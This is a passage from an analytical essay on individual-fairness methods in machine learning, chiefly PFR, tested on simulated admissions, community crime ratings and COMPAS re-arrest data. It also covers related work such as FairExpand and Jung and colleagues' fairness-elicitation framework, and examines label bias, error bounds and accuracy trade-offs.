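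The design allowed few conflicting pairs. If the judge ranked everybody correctly and used ten bands, then with pass rates of 51% and 48%, only the two middle bands would contain both people who pass and people who fail, and about 3% of the links between the groups would join applicants with different labels. In the loan example, a link reduced accuracy when it joined profiles with different repayment rates. Here the scores and the group fully determine who completes the degree, so each applicant's chance of success is either 0 or 1, and nearly all the links join applicants with the same chance.

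A human panel would have a harder task, because it would need to know that one group's supplementary scores were inflated and by roughly how much. The simulated judge got this information from group-specific models, and the simulation does not test what happens when a panel corrects too much or too little.

The comparison with unmodified data also gave PFR an advantage. Lahoti and colleagues removed the group from the unmodified data, so a model trained on that data could not apply a different pass mark to each group. PFR must have used the group, at least in the version with three attributes. It described each applicant with two numbers. If it had started from the two scores alone, V would only have rotated them, which does not help a logistic regression. If the unmodified data had included the group, an ordinary logistic regression could have learned the correct rule from the labels without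 any judgements, because the rule is a weighted sum of the three attributes with a single cut-off.

The model trained on unmodified data may also have been weak because Lahoti and colleagues gave the competing methods the judge's answers as 600 extra columns, one for each training applicant. These columns contain no judgements for new applicants, so a model that relied on them would do worse in the test. According to the published description, ranking applicants by their plain total gives an AUC of about 0.97 with no training, higher than the 0.95 that PFR reached with 600 questions.

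Links have more to correct when the inflation is larger. In another version of the simulation, admission test scores average 110 in the privileged group and 100 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The pass marks for the sum of test score and grades are 210 and 200, so they again differ by exactly the amount of the inflation. A single cut-off halfway between the pass marks misclassifies about 29% of applicants, and the unadjusted sum has an AUC of about 0.86.

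That assumption determines the result. Suppose instead that coaching makes people more likely to finish, so that the correct pass mark is 0.5 for everybody. The applicants' scores stay the same, and the judge still links equal ranks. The original result is then exactly reversed: a model that uses the plain total makes no errors, while a model that fully follows the links misclassifies about 12% of applicants. Only the labels distinguish the two situations, and here they are correct by construction.

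The simulation shows that fairness judgements can improve accuracy when an attribute means different things in different groups and the judges know it. The improvement carries over to people whom nobody judged. The simulation provides no evidence about label bias, because the distortion is in the supplementary score and the labels are true outcomes.

Lahoti and colleagues suggest that human judgement should perhaps prevail when it conflicts with the labels, for example because it expresses a policy of affirmative action. They also assume that judges largely agree. Without this agreement, they expect PFR to lose its advantage but to do no worse than other methods. This is plausible if the judges' mistakes are random or if developers respond by lowering γ. But PFR can do worse than unmodified data if the judges all make the same mistake, as in the example with a common pass mark.

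### Methods for mistaken or missing judgements

Later research has relaxed the requirement that judges answer correctly. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a distance using only the kind of easy question that Ilvento relied on: is person i more similar to j or to k? They assume that judges choose the nearer person more often the clearer the difference is. If d is the true distance, the chance that a judge picks k is

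exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

When j and k are equally far from i, the judge is equally likely to pick either one. When the squared distances are 2 and 0, the judge picks the nearer person 88% of the time. Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people grows, despite the judge's mistakes. In their experiments, models trained to be fair under the learned distance were almost equally fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1%.

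The judges in these experiments were also simulated. Olson and colleagues used half of all possible questions, or about 840,000 answers for 120 invented people. The proof covers random mistakes around a correct distance, but a prejudice shared by all the judges would become part of the distance the method learns.

FairExpand, which Salganik and colleagues introduced in December 2025, starts from only 20 to 50 known similar pairs and predicts more. It works on networks, such as papers connected by citations. A neural network first learns to classify the items, with a penalty for giving different outputs to the two items in a known similar pair. This penalty has the same form as the fairness term in PFR. Another model then predicts which further pairs are similar, and FairExpand adds ten of them. It repeats the two steps 15 times.

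Without a further adjustment, the added pairs almost always joined items that already had a known similar partner. Salganik and colleagues therefore choose a fifth of the new pairs at random, and at least 40% of the items in the final similarity graph were not in the original one. But no evidence supports the roughly 30 random pairs among the 150 added, and they are comparable in number to the 20 to 50 pairs known at the start. If the items were people, some would get the same treatment as someone chosen at random.

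The table compares FairExpand with PFR and a standard network model that ignores fairness. F1 measures classification quality, and a perfect score is 1. Bias is the total squared difference in outputs between similar items, so lower is fairer.

| Network | Standard model: F1, bias | PFR: F1, bias | FairExpand: F1, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92, 32,624 | 0.46, 21 | 0.78, 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93, 62,277 | 0.39, 33 | 0.81, 5,712 |
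| Flickr | 0.51, 10,506 | 0.44, 26 | 0.42, 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87, 2,094 | 0.55, 1.7 | 0.86, 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86, 360 | 0.37, 0.0 | 0.85, 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76, 111 | 0.24, 0.0 | 0.76, 77 |

PFR removed nearly all the bias, but on every network except Flickr it also lost a large part of the classification quality. It was at a disadvantage because it uses only the items' attributes, not the connections between them. Salganik and colleagues combined preserved F1 and reduced bias into one score, weighted 70% and 30%, and FairExpand came first on five of the six networks. The order depends on these weights. With equal weights, the averages in the table would put PFR ahead on Pubmed, by 0.82 to 0.65, and on Cora, by 0.72 to 0.63.

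Instead of asking experts in this test, Salganik and colleagues calculated similarity from the items' attributes and then hid most of the results to imitate an expert with little time. They also ran a check that used half of the attributes for similarity and the other half for classification, and FairExpand still reduced bias on all six networks. But an expert on admissions might know that a test score is inflated, which no calculation from the scores alone would reveal. Because FairExpand spreads a few judgements through a dataset, it would also spread a mistaken one.

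## Neighbourhood safety: residents' ratings against crime records

Lahoti and colleagues also tested PFR on American crime data, using fairness judgements from residents that did not closely match the recorded outcomes. The "individuals" in this test are whole communities, most of them small, so individual fairness means that two communities that residents consider equally safe should get similar predictions.

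### The records and the ratings

The records come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), which combines the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. Researchers still use these data to test fairness methods. For example, *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) ranks the communities by violent crime and treats their poverty rate as the protected attribute.

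The dataset gives the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents in each community. Lahoti and colleagues used this rate to label each of 1,993 communities "violent" or "not violent". They treated communities without a white majority as the protected group. They labelled 35% of the majority-white communities and 86% of the others "violent".

For the judgements, Lahoti and colleagues collected crime and safety ratings from Niche, a website where current and past residents review places. They averaged the one-to-five-star ratings for each of about 1,500 communities and linked communities with equal ratings in the fairness graph.

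Niche also publishes its own safety grades, but these would have mostly repeated the crime records. FBI crime rates counted for 82.5% of the 2018 grades and residents' ratings for 7.5%, according to the City of Round Rock's *Round Rock ranked safest city in Texas, No. 5 in America*.

### What PFR gained and lost

Only PFR's predictions were more consistent with the ratings than those of a model trained on the original attributes. The competing methods received the ratings as an extra attribute, but this did not improve their consistency.

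PFR reached a consistency of 68% with all the ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. With 30% to 40% of the ratings, it came close to the full result. If the predictions are yes or no, a consistency of 68% means that about a third of linked pairs still got different predictions. Labelling half the communities "violent" at random would give a consistency of about 50%.

Consistency improved, but overall AUC fell by a few percentage points when Lahoti and colleagues gave the ratings more influence. They explain that the ratings were not strongly aligned with the label. AUC fell slightly among majority-white communities and rose among the others, which they present as a benefit to historically disadvantaged groups. However, they measured this rise against the crime records, so it shows that PFR ranked the protected communities in an order closer to those records, not that the records were wrong.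 AUC within a group also leaves out comparisons between communities in different groups, which count towards overall AUC.

PFR's predictions also became less consistent for communities with similar attributes. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), law enforcement officials and academics helped choose these attributes to define which communities are similar from the perspective of law enforcement. Communities that are similar from that perspective can still feel different to their residents. Lahoti and colleagues leave the designers of each application to decide which kind of similarity should take priority.

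Finally, PFR labelled nearly the same share of each group "violent". Given the recorded base rates, equal shares are only possible with many errors.

### Why equal rates force errors

A model can make two kinds of error: false alarms, where it predicts "violent" and the record disagrees, and misses, where it fails to predict a recorded "violent". Let F and M be the shares of a group's communities with each error. False alarms raise the predicted rate above the recorded rate and misses lower it, so

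predicted rate − recorded rate = F − M

A group's error rate, F + M, is at least as large as the difference between F and M, which is the gap between the group's predicted and recorded rates.

If a model labels the same share s of both groups "violent", the two error rates add up to at least

|s − 0.35| + |0.86 − s| ≥ 0.86 − 0.35 = 0.51

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound for every possible model, so at least one group has an error rate of 25.5% or more. The table gives the minimum errors for several values of s.

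| Share labelled "violent" in both groups | Minimum error, majority-white communities | Minimum error, other communities |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 51% |
| 50% | 15% | 36% |
| 60.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 86% | 51% | 0% |

The overall error rate can be low despite these errors if one group is small. Suppose a fifth of all communities were in the protected group and the model labelled 35% of each group "violent". The lowest possible overall error rate would be about 10%, but all of those errors would be in the protected group, where more than half the predictions would be wrong.

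Between 35% and 86%, the unavoidable errors are false alarms in majority-white communities and misses in the others. Whether a miss helps or harms a community depends on how people use the prediction. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) suggests that crime predictions can affect police resources, property values and business investment. A community wrongly predicted to be safe might keep its investors but get less help from the police.

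PFR's selection rates were only nearly equal, so the bound is slightly lower. If the groups' rates differed by 5 points, the error rates would have to add up to at least 46 points instead of 51.

Lahoti and colleagues also report nearly equal false positive and false negative rates for the two groups. Because the base rates differ, the selection rates can also be nearly equal only if the predictions are weak. With equal error rates, the difference in selection rates is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates, 0.51. A 5-point difference in selection rates would therefore mean that the model flagged communities recorded as violent only about 10 points more often than the rest. For example, it might flag 60% of the communities recorded as violent and 50% of the others. The error rates would then be about 47% in majority-white communities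 and 41% in the protected group, far above the minimum.

All these errors are disagreements with the records, so they matter less if the records are wrong. If the two groups really contained equal shares of violent communities, the same inequality implies that the shares of wrong labels in the two groups would add up to at least 51 percentage points. The records would then be wrong about at least a quarter of the communities in at least one group.

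### How crime figures can mislead

Police figures miss many crimes. Quillian and Pager (2001), in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, note that some victims do not report crimes because they speak no English, fear contact with the police or rely on private security firms. Police also fail to record some reported crimes. Both problems mainly affect less serious crimes, so murder counts are probably more reliable than assault counts.

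The recorded gap between the groups can be smaller or larger than the true one. If residents of the protected communities are more reluctant to call the police, under-reporting hides part of the gap, and equal selection rates are even less accurate than they appear. The true gap is narrower than the recorded one if police record more of the same conduct in those communities, as can also happen with arrests.

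Police forces also count crimes differently. The dataset defines violent crime as murder, rape, robbery and assault. Some states disputed how to count rapes, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository left out communities with missing counts, many of them in the Midwest. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), a study of how language models judge neighbourhood safety, uses police data from Chicago and Los Angeles. The two cities record crimes under different schemes, so violent crime can't be defined identically for both. The study therefore compares neighbourhoods only within each city, whereas the PFR test compares communities across the whole country.

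A crime rate per resident can also mislead. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* excludes areas of Los Angeles with fewer than 500 residents, such as parks, because crimes happen there but hardly anyone lives there. A small town with a busy shopping or nightlife district could have a milder form of this problem, since visitors can be victims or offenders but don't count as residents.

Lahoti and colleagues do not state their cut-off for labelling a community "violent". Communities just above and below it get opposite labels even if residents rate them equally, and small errors in the crime figures can change those labels.

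The cut-off also affects the gap in base rates. Suppose crime rates in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Raising the cut-off by two standard deviations would reduce the share of communities labelled violent from 35% to about 1% in one group and from 86% to about 18% in the other. The gap, and with it the minimum sum of errors under equal selection rates, would fall from 51 points to 17 without any change in crime rates.

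### How residents' ratings can mislead

The ratings and the crime figures describe different periods. The crime figures are from 1995, while the ratings come from a website that was collecting reviews in the late 2010s. If a community became safer in between, its old crime rate and its newer rating could both be correct.

An average rating also hides disagreement. A community where every reviewer gives three stars has the same average as one where half give one star and half give five. Lahoti acknowledges that PFR's assumption of agreement among judges needs further work.

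Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the ratings favour African-American neighbourhoods because residents tend to view the safety of their own area positively. But residents of majority-white communities also rate their own area, and if everybody added half a star, the comparison between the groups would not change. This tendency would favour the protected group only if its residents were more generous than others.

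Research on perceived crime gives a reason to expect the opposite bias. Quillian and Pager used surveys in which 2,796 residents of Chicago (1978), 4,494 residents of Seattle (1990) and 609 residents of Baltimore (1994) answered questions about crime or safety in their own neighbourhood. They matched the answers to census data and police records. For Chicago and Seattle, they also estimated local crime from the share of respondents who had been victims, which captures unreported crimes.

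In all three cities, residents perceived more crime where more of their neighbours were Black, even when recorded crime, poverty and other characteristics were the same. In Chicago, perceived crime was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each standard-deviation increase in the share of young Black men, but only 0.09 higher for the same increase in the police-recorded crime rate. In Seattle, recorded crime had a slightly stronger association with perceived crime than the share of young Black men did (0.076 against 0.057).

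Quillian and Pager consider racial stereotypes the most plausible explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a neighbourhood characteristic they measured badly or not at all. Their estimates of victimisation in Chicago relied on about 26 respondents per census tract, so some of the apparent effect of race could reflect real crime that neither measure captured. But white people who most strongly associate race with crime tend to avoid mixed neighbourhoods, so the surveys included few of their opinions about such places. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

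If the Niche ratings follow the same pattern, they are too harsh on communities with many Black residents. Correcting the ratings would raise them and link these communities to majority-white ones that residents consider safer, which would probably increase the conflict with the crime records. If the ratings were instead too generous to these communities, correcting them would tend to reduce the conflict.

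The direction of the bias may also depend on who writes the reviews. In Chicago and Baltimore, Black residents perceived less crime than white residents of comparable neighbourhoods. The Chicago estimates imply that a Black resident of a neighbourhood that is 9% young Black men would perceive about as much crime as a white resident of a neighbourhood with the same crime rate and no young Black men. Above 9%, the Black resident would perceive more.

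In Seattle, each additional percentage point of young Black men in a neighbourhood's population raised the odds of a less favourable answer about safety by about 11% among white residents but only 2% among Black residents. There was no such difference in Chicago. According to Newswise's summary, a study by Sampson and Raudenbush likewise found that racial composition influenced Black residents' perceptions of disorder at least as much as white residents'. *Strangers, Neighbors, and Race* proposes that stereotypes about crime are less common among people who regularly talk to neighbours of other races. An average Niche rating doesn't show the reviewers' race or how often they talk to neighbours of other races.

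This research applies only partly to the PFR test, because the test's protected group is every community without a white majority, including mostly Latino or Asian ones. A survey of crime victims in the same communities and years would provide a check on both the ratings and the police figures. It would need many more respondents per tract than the Chicago survey had, because serious violence is too rare for a few dozen answers to give a reliable rate.

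## Re-arrest predictions: a small loss overall and a gain for Black defendants

Lahoti and colleagues also tested PFR on individual defendants, and found that giving the fairness graph more influence slightly reduced AUC overall but raised it among Black defendants. They interpret this rise as a benefit to a historically disadvantaged group. Whether the rise is related to discrimination depends on what kind of error the arrest records contain.

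### The Broward County records

COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to public criminal records up to April 2016. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, most of the analysis counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count.

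ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants scored 5 or more. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants scored below 5.

The records contain clerical errors. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a sample of 400. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that the two-year files left out people without a new arrest if ProPublica could not follow them for two years, but kept reoffenders it could not follow for that long. This mistake made reoffending look more common than it was. It probably affects base rates more than AUC, which does not depend on how common re-arrest is.

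Lahoti and colleagues used 8,803 records from this collection. They describe the label only as re-arrest, without stating a period. The base rates were 55% for Black defendants and 41% for everyone else, slightly above the 51% and 38% calculated from ProPublica's two-year counts.

### Linking defendants of equal rank

Lahoti and colleagues considered it virtually impossible for a human judge to compare Black defendants with others without historical bias. They therefore ranked defendants within each group by COMPAS score and linked defendants across the two groups by those ranks. Their summary of the paper lists COMPAS among the datasets with human judgements, but these links came from a commercial algorithm's scores.

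The graph is based on the assumption that people of equal rank are equally deserving, "irrespective of their true risk", as Lahoti and colleagues put it. In ProPublica's two-year sample, 59% of Black defendants and 32% of the others scored 5 or more. The middle-ranked Black defendant therefore had a medium or high score, while the middle-ranked defendant in the other group had a low score. A graph built from that sample would link these two.

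Lahoti and colleagues justify the separate rankings partly by stating that COMPAS scores are relative to a group and not meant for comparison across groups. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) supports only part of this. A score gives a person's position in a reference group. Someone who scores 4, for example, looks riskier than 30% of that group and less risky than 60%. But the guide lists eight reference groups, which differ by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or all combined). None is defined by race. A Black man and a white man assessed against the same reference group have scores on the same scale, so COMPAS did not require the researchers to rank them separately.

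The warning does apply to sex. By default, COMPAS scores women relative to other women. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. The graph ranks women and men together within each race, so it probably places some women above men with a higher recorded risk.

Black and white defendants with equal scores were re-arrested at similar rates, a property researchers call calibration. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 were re-arrested. Because the two groups' scores are distributed differently, equal ranks within each group correspond to different re-arrest rates, so the links conflict with the labels.

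### How AUC can rise in a group and fall overall

As Lahoti and colleagues increased γ, the weight of the fairness graph, AUC rose among Black defendants and fell slightly among other defendants. Overall AUC fell by a few percentage points. PFR also gave positive predictions to the two groups at nearly equal rates, and its error rates were nearly equal across the groups.

The evidence on individual fairness is less clear. Consistency across the links rose with γ, but in the main comparison PFR did about as well on this measure as the other methods that re-describe the data. In their closing discussion, Lahoti and colleagues describe PFR as consistently the best on individual fairness, by a substantial margin, which does not fit their COMPAS result.

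The changes in AUC are compatible because overall AUC also compares people from different groups. Among 100 Black defendants and 100 others with the base rates above, 96 people are re-arrested and 104 are not. Pairing each re-arrested person with each person who was not re-arrested gives 9,984 pairs, and 51% of them contain people from different groups. The AUC values in the table are invented.

| Re-arrested person | Person without a new arrest | Share of pairs | AUC without links | AUC with links |
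|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 25% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Other | Other | 24% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Black | Other | 33% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Other | Black | 18% | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Without links, the model tends to give Black defendants higher scores. In cross-group pairs, this improves the ranking when the re-arrested person is Black and worsens it when the re-arrested person belongs to the other group. Links between equal ranks remove most of the difference in scores. Because re-arrest is more common among Black defendants in the records, the pairs that get worse outnumber the cross-group pairs that get better, and overall AUC falls.

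Lahoti and colleagues say the graph conflicts with the labels because it is built to oppose subordination, "or equivalently" because the labels reflect past discrimination. These explanations are not equivalent, because if the groups' true rates of reoffending differed, links between people of equal rank would conflict even with perfectly accurate labels.

### Why a constant arrest bias cannot explain the gain

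If police catch the same share of reoffenders throughout a group, whatever their other attributes, and arrest nobody who is innocent, recorded risk is true risk multiplied by that share. For example, if police catch three-quarters of Black reoffenders, true risks of 20%, 40% and 60% become recorded risks of 15%, 30% and 45%, which are too low but in the right order.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, show what this does to AUC:

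recorded AUC = (1 − ρ) × true AUC + ρ/2

Here ρ (rho) is the share of people without a recorded re-arrest who did reoffend. AUC compares pairs made up of one person who was re-arrested and one who was not. With probability ρ, the second person is a reoffender whom the police missed. In that case both people reoffended and only chance determined which one was re-arrested, so the model ranks the re-arrested person higher half the time. Every other pair consists of a reoffender and a non-reoffender.

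With ρ = 0.2, a true AUC of 0.75 appears as 0.70 and a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Both models look worse than they are, but the better one still scores higher. Wrongful arrests at a constant rate have the same effect, provided that people who are re-arrested are still more likely to have offended than people who are not.

Under such a bias, the labels already point towards the best ordering within a group, so the links have nothing to correct there. The bias alone therefore cannot explain why Black defendants' AUC rose. The rise would still be genuine, because an ordering of Black defendants that fits the records better would also fit true offending better, and by a wider margin than the records show.

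Unequal policing can, however, distort comparisons between groups. Suppose police catch three-quarters of Black reoffenders and half of other reoffenders. A Black defendant with a true risk of 50% then has a recorded risk of 37.5%, while a defendant from another group with a true risk of 60% has a recorded risk of 30%. The records rank these two defendants in the wrong order, so a model that ranks them correctly will tend to have a lower overall AUC. Unequal policing could therefore explain the loss in overall AUC, but not the gain within the Black group that Lahoti and colleagues present as the benefit.

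### Other explanations for the gain

One possible explanation for the gain is the information in the COMPAS scores. Northpointe calculates them from criminal history and a questionnaire about matters such as substance abuse, schooling and family background, and the recidivism score is meant to predict a new offence within two years. Linking people by these scores gives PFR information about which attributes go with higher predicted risk. The competing methods had the ranks only for the training data, so an ordinary model that had the COMPAS scores at prediction time would be a fairer comparison. But this explanation is incomplete. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the scores predict about equally well for Black and white defendants in the Broward data, with an AUC of about 0.69 for both, so the information in them should have helped the other defendants as well.

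Links can also improve a shared model that ranked one group poorly. Suppose Black defendants change address more often, but address changes are unrelated to re-arrest within either group. A model without access to race will use address changes as a substitute for race because that improves its comparisons between groups, even though they only add noise to the ranking within each group. PFR's links reduce the influence of address changes because this attribute separates people whom the graph joins. The gap in re-arrest rates between the groups could come from biased arrests or from a real difference in offending, and the effect on the model would be the same. Training a separate ordinary model for each group would show how much of the gain comes from removing this noise.

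A shortage of data on Black defendants is a less likely cause, since they made up 51% of ProPublica's two-year sample.

At γ = 0, where the comparison starts, PFR can discard attributes that predict re-arrest when it compresses the data, so some of the rise may just come from recovering that information. Lahoti and colleagues report that PFR's overall AUC was typically within two points of the best method on each dataset, so it was competitive but did not generally improve on the alternatives.

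Arrest bias may also vary with a person's attributes, in which case the records can rank people within a group incorrectly. Suppose two sets of Black defendants all have a true risk of 40%, but one set lives in a heavily patrolled district where police catch 75% of reoffenders, and the other lives where police catch 50%. Their recorded risks are then 30% and 20%. A model that ranks residents of the patrolled district higher will gain recorded AUC, although their true risk is no higher. A method that removed this distortion would tend to lower recorded AUC among Black defendants, so the observed rise is not a sign of such a correction. The rise could mean that COMPAS scores share the distortion, because they draw on criminal history.

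Chance is hard to rule out. If Lahoti and colleagues held out 30% of the records, each test set contained roughly 1,300 Black defendants, and an AUC near 0.70 would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing two settings of γ on the same people is more precise than estimating a single AUC, and they averaged their results over ten runs. The same pattern appeared in the neighbourhood data, which makes chance less likely.

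None of these explanations requires the links to have corrected discrimination in the labels. The gain is a closer match to the records, which is one of the three kinds of gain in the loan example. It does not show that more Black defendants would go free or that predictions about them came closer to the truth.

### The cost in public safety

AUC does not measure how a worse ranking affects the public. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this effect for 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, using arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. They trained their own risk model without race, and it reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS.

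They value a detention rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount for the burden of detaining each person. If that burden equals a fraction c of the value of preventing one crime, detaining someone is worthwhile when their risk of committing a violent crime is at least c, so the best rule uses the same cut-off for everyone. If the law requires equal detention rates across races, the best rule detains the same share of each racial group, starting with the riskiest people, which normally means a different cut-off for each race.

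Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. The table shows the effect of three fairness rules relative to the single cut-off.

| Fairness rule | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
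| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Equal detention rates come closest to PFR's graph. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an earlier method that replaces each risk score with the person's percentile in their own racial group, so that a single cut-off detains the same share of each group. Requiring strict equality across PFR's links would have nearly the same effect, and PFR already made positive predictions at nearly equal rates for the groups.

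Suppose 160 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for a violent crime if released, which is about the rate in ProPublica's sample. Using the single cut-off, the court detains 300 people, including 90 of these 160, and releases the other 70. Under equal detention rates, the court would detain 51 lower-risk people in place of 51 higher-risk people, and a 9% increase from 70 would mean about six more people arrested for violence.

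The single cut-off also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of Black defendants but 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend the single cut-off because it holds everybody to the same standard. With separate cut-offs, a Black defendant may go free while an equally risky white defendant stays in jail, and they expect American courts to apply their strictest constitutional test to such a rule. This is an argument from individual fairness that treats people as similar if they have the same estimated risk. PFR's graph instead treats them as similar if they have the same rank in their group. When the groups' risk distributions differ, no rule that uses risk to decide can fully satisfy both definitions of similarity.

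The estimates cover only defendants who spent two years free or were arrested for a violent crime within that time, so they may not hold for people the courts kept in jail. They also leave out the long-term effects of detention on defendants and their communities.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to calling lost agreement with the labels a "cost of fairness", because this makes fairness the side that needs justifying. One could equally speak of a cost of accuracy. They acknowledge Corbett-Davies and colleagues as an exception, since that paper also counts the racial disparities that result from maximising public safety. Their objection applies more strongly to the AUC figures for PFR, which are based on arrests of any kind, than to an estimate based on violent crime, if arrests for violence are the more reliable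 record.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that unequal policing can make arrest data understate the risk posed by white defendants, but they consider the problem smaller for serious crime. They cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched both victims' reports and people's own accounts of their offending.

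The evidence of bias is stronger for minor offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Minor offences make up most arrests in existing data, so a label that counts any re-arrest is more exposed to this bias than one that counts only re-arrests for violence.

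Fogliato and colleagues then asked how much undetected offending it would take to overturn conclusions about COMPAS. They assumed that the records were right for Black defendants and that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. If these hidden reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, the two groups would reoffend at the same rate, and the true AUC for white defendants could be between 0.51 and 0.84, depending on which people the police had missed. Even if they made up only 5%, the range would be 0.63 to 0.76, which is far wider than the few points that PFR lost.

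These limits describe extreme cases in which the police missed only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring reoffenders, and Fogliato and colleagues consider them too cautious. If the police missed white reoffenders at random, the formula above gives a true AUC of about 0.74 with 12% hidden reoffenders. Not knowing which reoffenders escaped arrest creates much more uncertainty than not knowing how many did.

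Calibration is also sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. If 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being recorded, that would be enough for a standard statistical test to reject the claim that COMPAS scores mean the same for both races. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be missing from the records, it would take 30. The argument that equal scores reflect equal risk therefore depends on nearly complete records.

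Equal reoffending rates would not make COMPAS fair either. With 12% hidden reoffenders, most of the scenarios that Fogliato and colleagues considered had larger racial gaps in error rates than the recorded data. Correcting the labels would therefore not necessarily remove the disparities.

For violent crime, the bias may be in the opposite direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders, possibly because police devote fewer resources to the least serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. If this holds in Broward County, the records understate violent offending by Black defendants relative to white defendants, and the loss from equal detention rates could exceed the estimated 9%. The role of race remains uncertain, because the strength and even the direction of its association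 with arrest in the study's regressions changed with the sample of crimes.

The same study found that the chance of arrest varies greatly between places and types of offence. This undermines the assumption that the chance is constant within each group, which was the condition for trusting the recorded order of Black defendants. According to the study, tools trained on arrests can also severely underestimate the risk of some offenders, such as sex offenders. Using links based on COMPAS ranks would not obviously fix this, because Northpointe also judges those scores largely by whether they predict arrests.

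## Asking people which defendants deserve the same treatment

In the COMPAS test of PFR, the links between defendants came from a commercial program's scores. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) asked people instead. They showed 43 undergraduates pairs of defendants from the same data, asked which pairs a system should treat equally, and trained a model to follow each student's answers. Following some students' answers barely reduced the model's accuracy, while following others' made it no more accurate than a coin flip.

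### From answers to constraints

Jung and colleagues start from the view that people often cannot define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. For two people, A and B, their framework offers four answers:

- A and B must get the same treatment.
- A must get treatment at least as good as B's.
- B must get treatment at least as good as A's.
- Any treatment of the two is acceptable.

A fairness graph has no equivalent of the two middle answers, because its links always require equal treatment. None of the four answers specifies which outcome a person should get. Jung and colleagues treat fairness as a comparison between people and use the training data to determine which outcome is correct. They illustrate the distinction with a remark attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser after protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He reportedly said that the police had hit him unjustly but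 not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too.

The finished system chooses at random among several yes-or-no models, so each person has some chance of a favourable prediction. Two tolerances loosen the judges' demands. One is γ (unrelated to the γ in PFR), the gap in chances that the system may leave between any two people. Suppose a judge says that Ben deserves treatment at least as good as Ana's, but Ana gets a favourable prediction 80% of the time and Ben 50%. The gap is 0.3, so if γ is 0.1, the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.2.

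The other tolerance, η (eta), limits the average excess over all the comparisons put to the judges, and each excess counts in proportion to the share of judges who want that constraint. If half the judges want this one, and they considered ten comparisons, it adds 0.2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.01 to the average. The training then looks for the lottery with the fewest errors that satisfies

P(a) − P(b) ≤ γ + α(a, b) for every pair, and average of w(a, b) × α(a, b) ≤ η

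Here P is the chance of a favourable prediction, α(a, b) is the excess for the pair, and w(a, b) is the share of judges who say b deserves treatment at least as good as a's. An answer of "same treatment" imposes the condition in both directions.

The program solves this problem as a game between two players. In each round, one player sets a penalty on every pair and raises it for pairs whose gap is still too large. The other player picks the yes-or-no model with the lowest total of errors and penalties. This is an ordinary classification task in which some mistakes count more than others. A favourable prediction adds more to the total for people the system has been treating too well relative to their partners, and less for those partners. The final lottery draws at random from the models from all the rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds and a perfect method for the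 classification step, the lottery's error can be brought as close to the lowest possible as the developer wants. In practice they used an approximate method, and the results settled within about 1,000 rounds.

### What the students' answers cost

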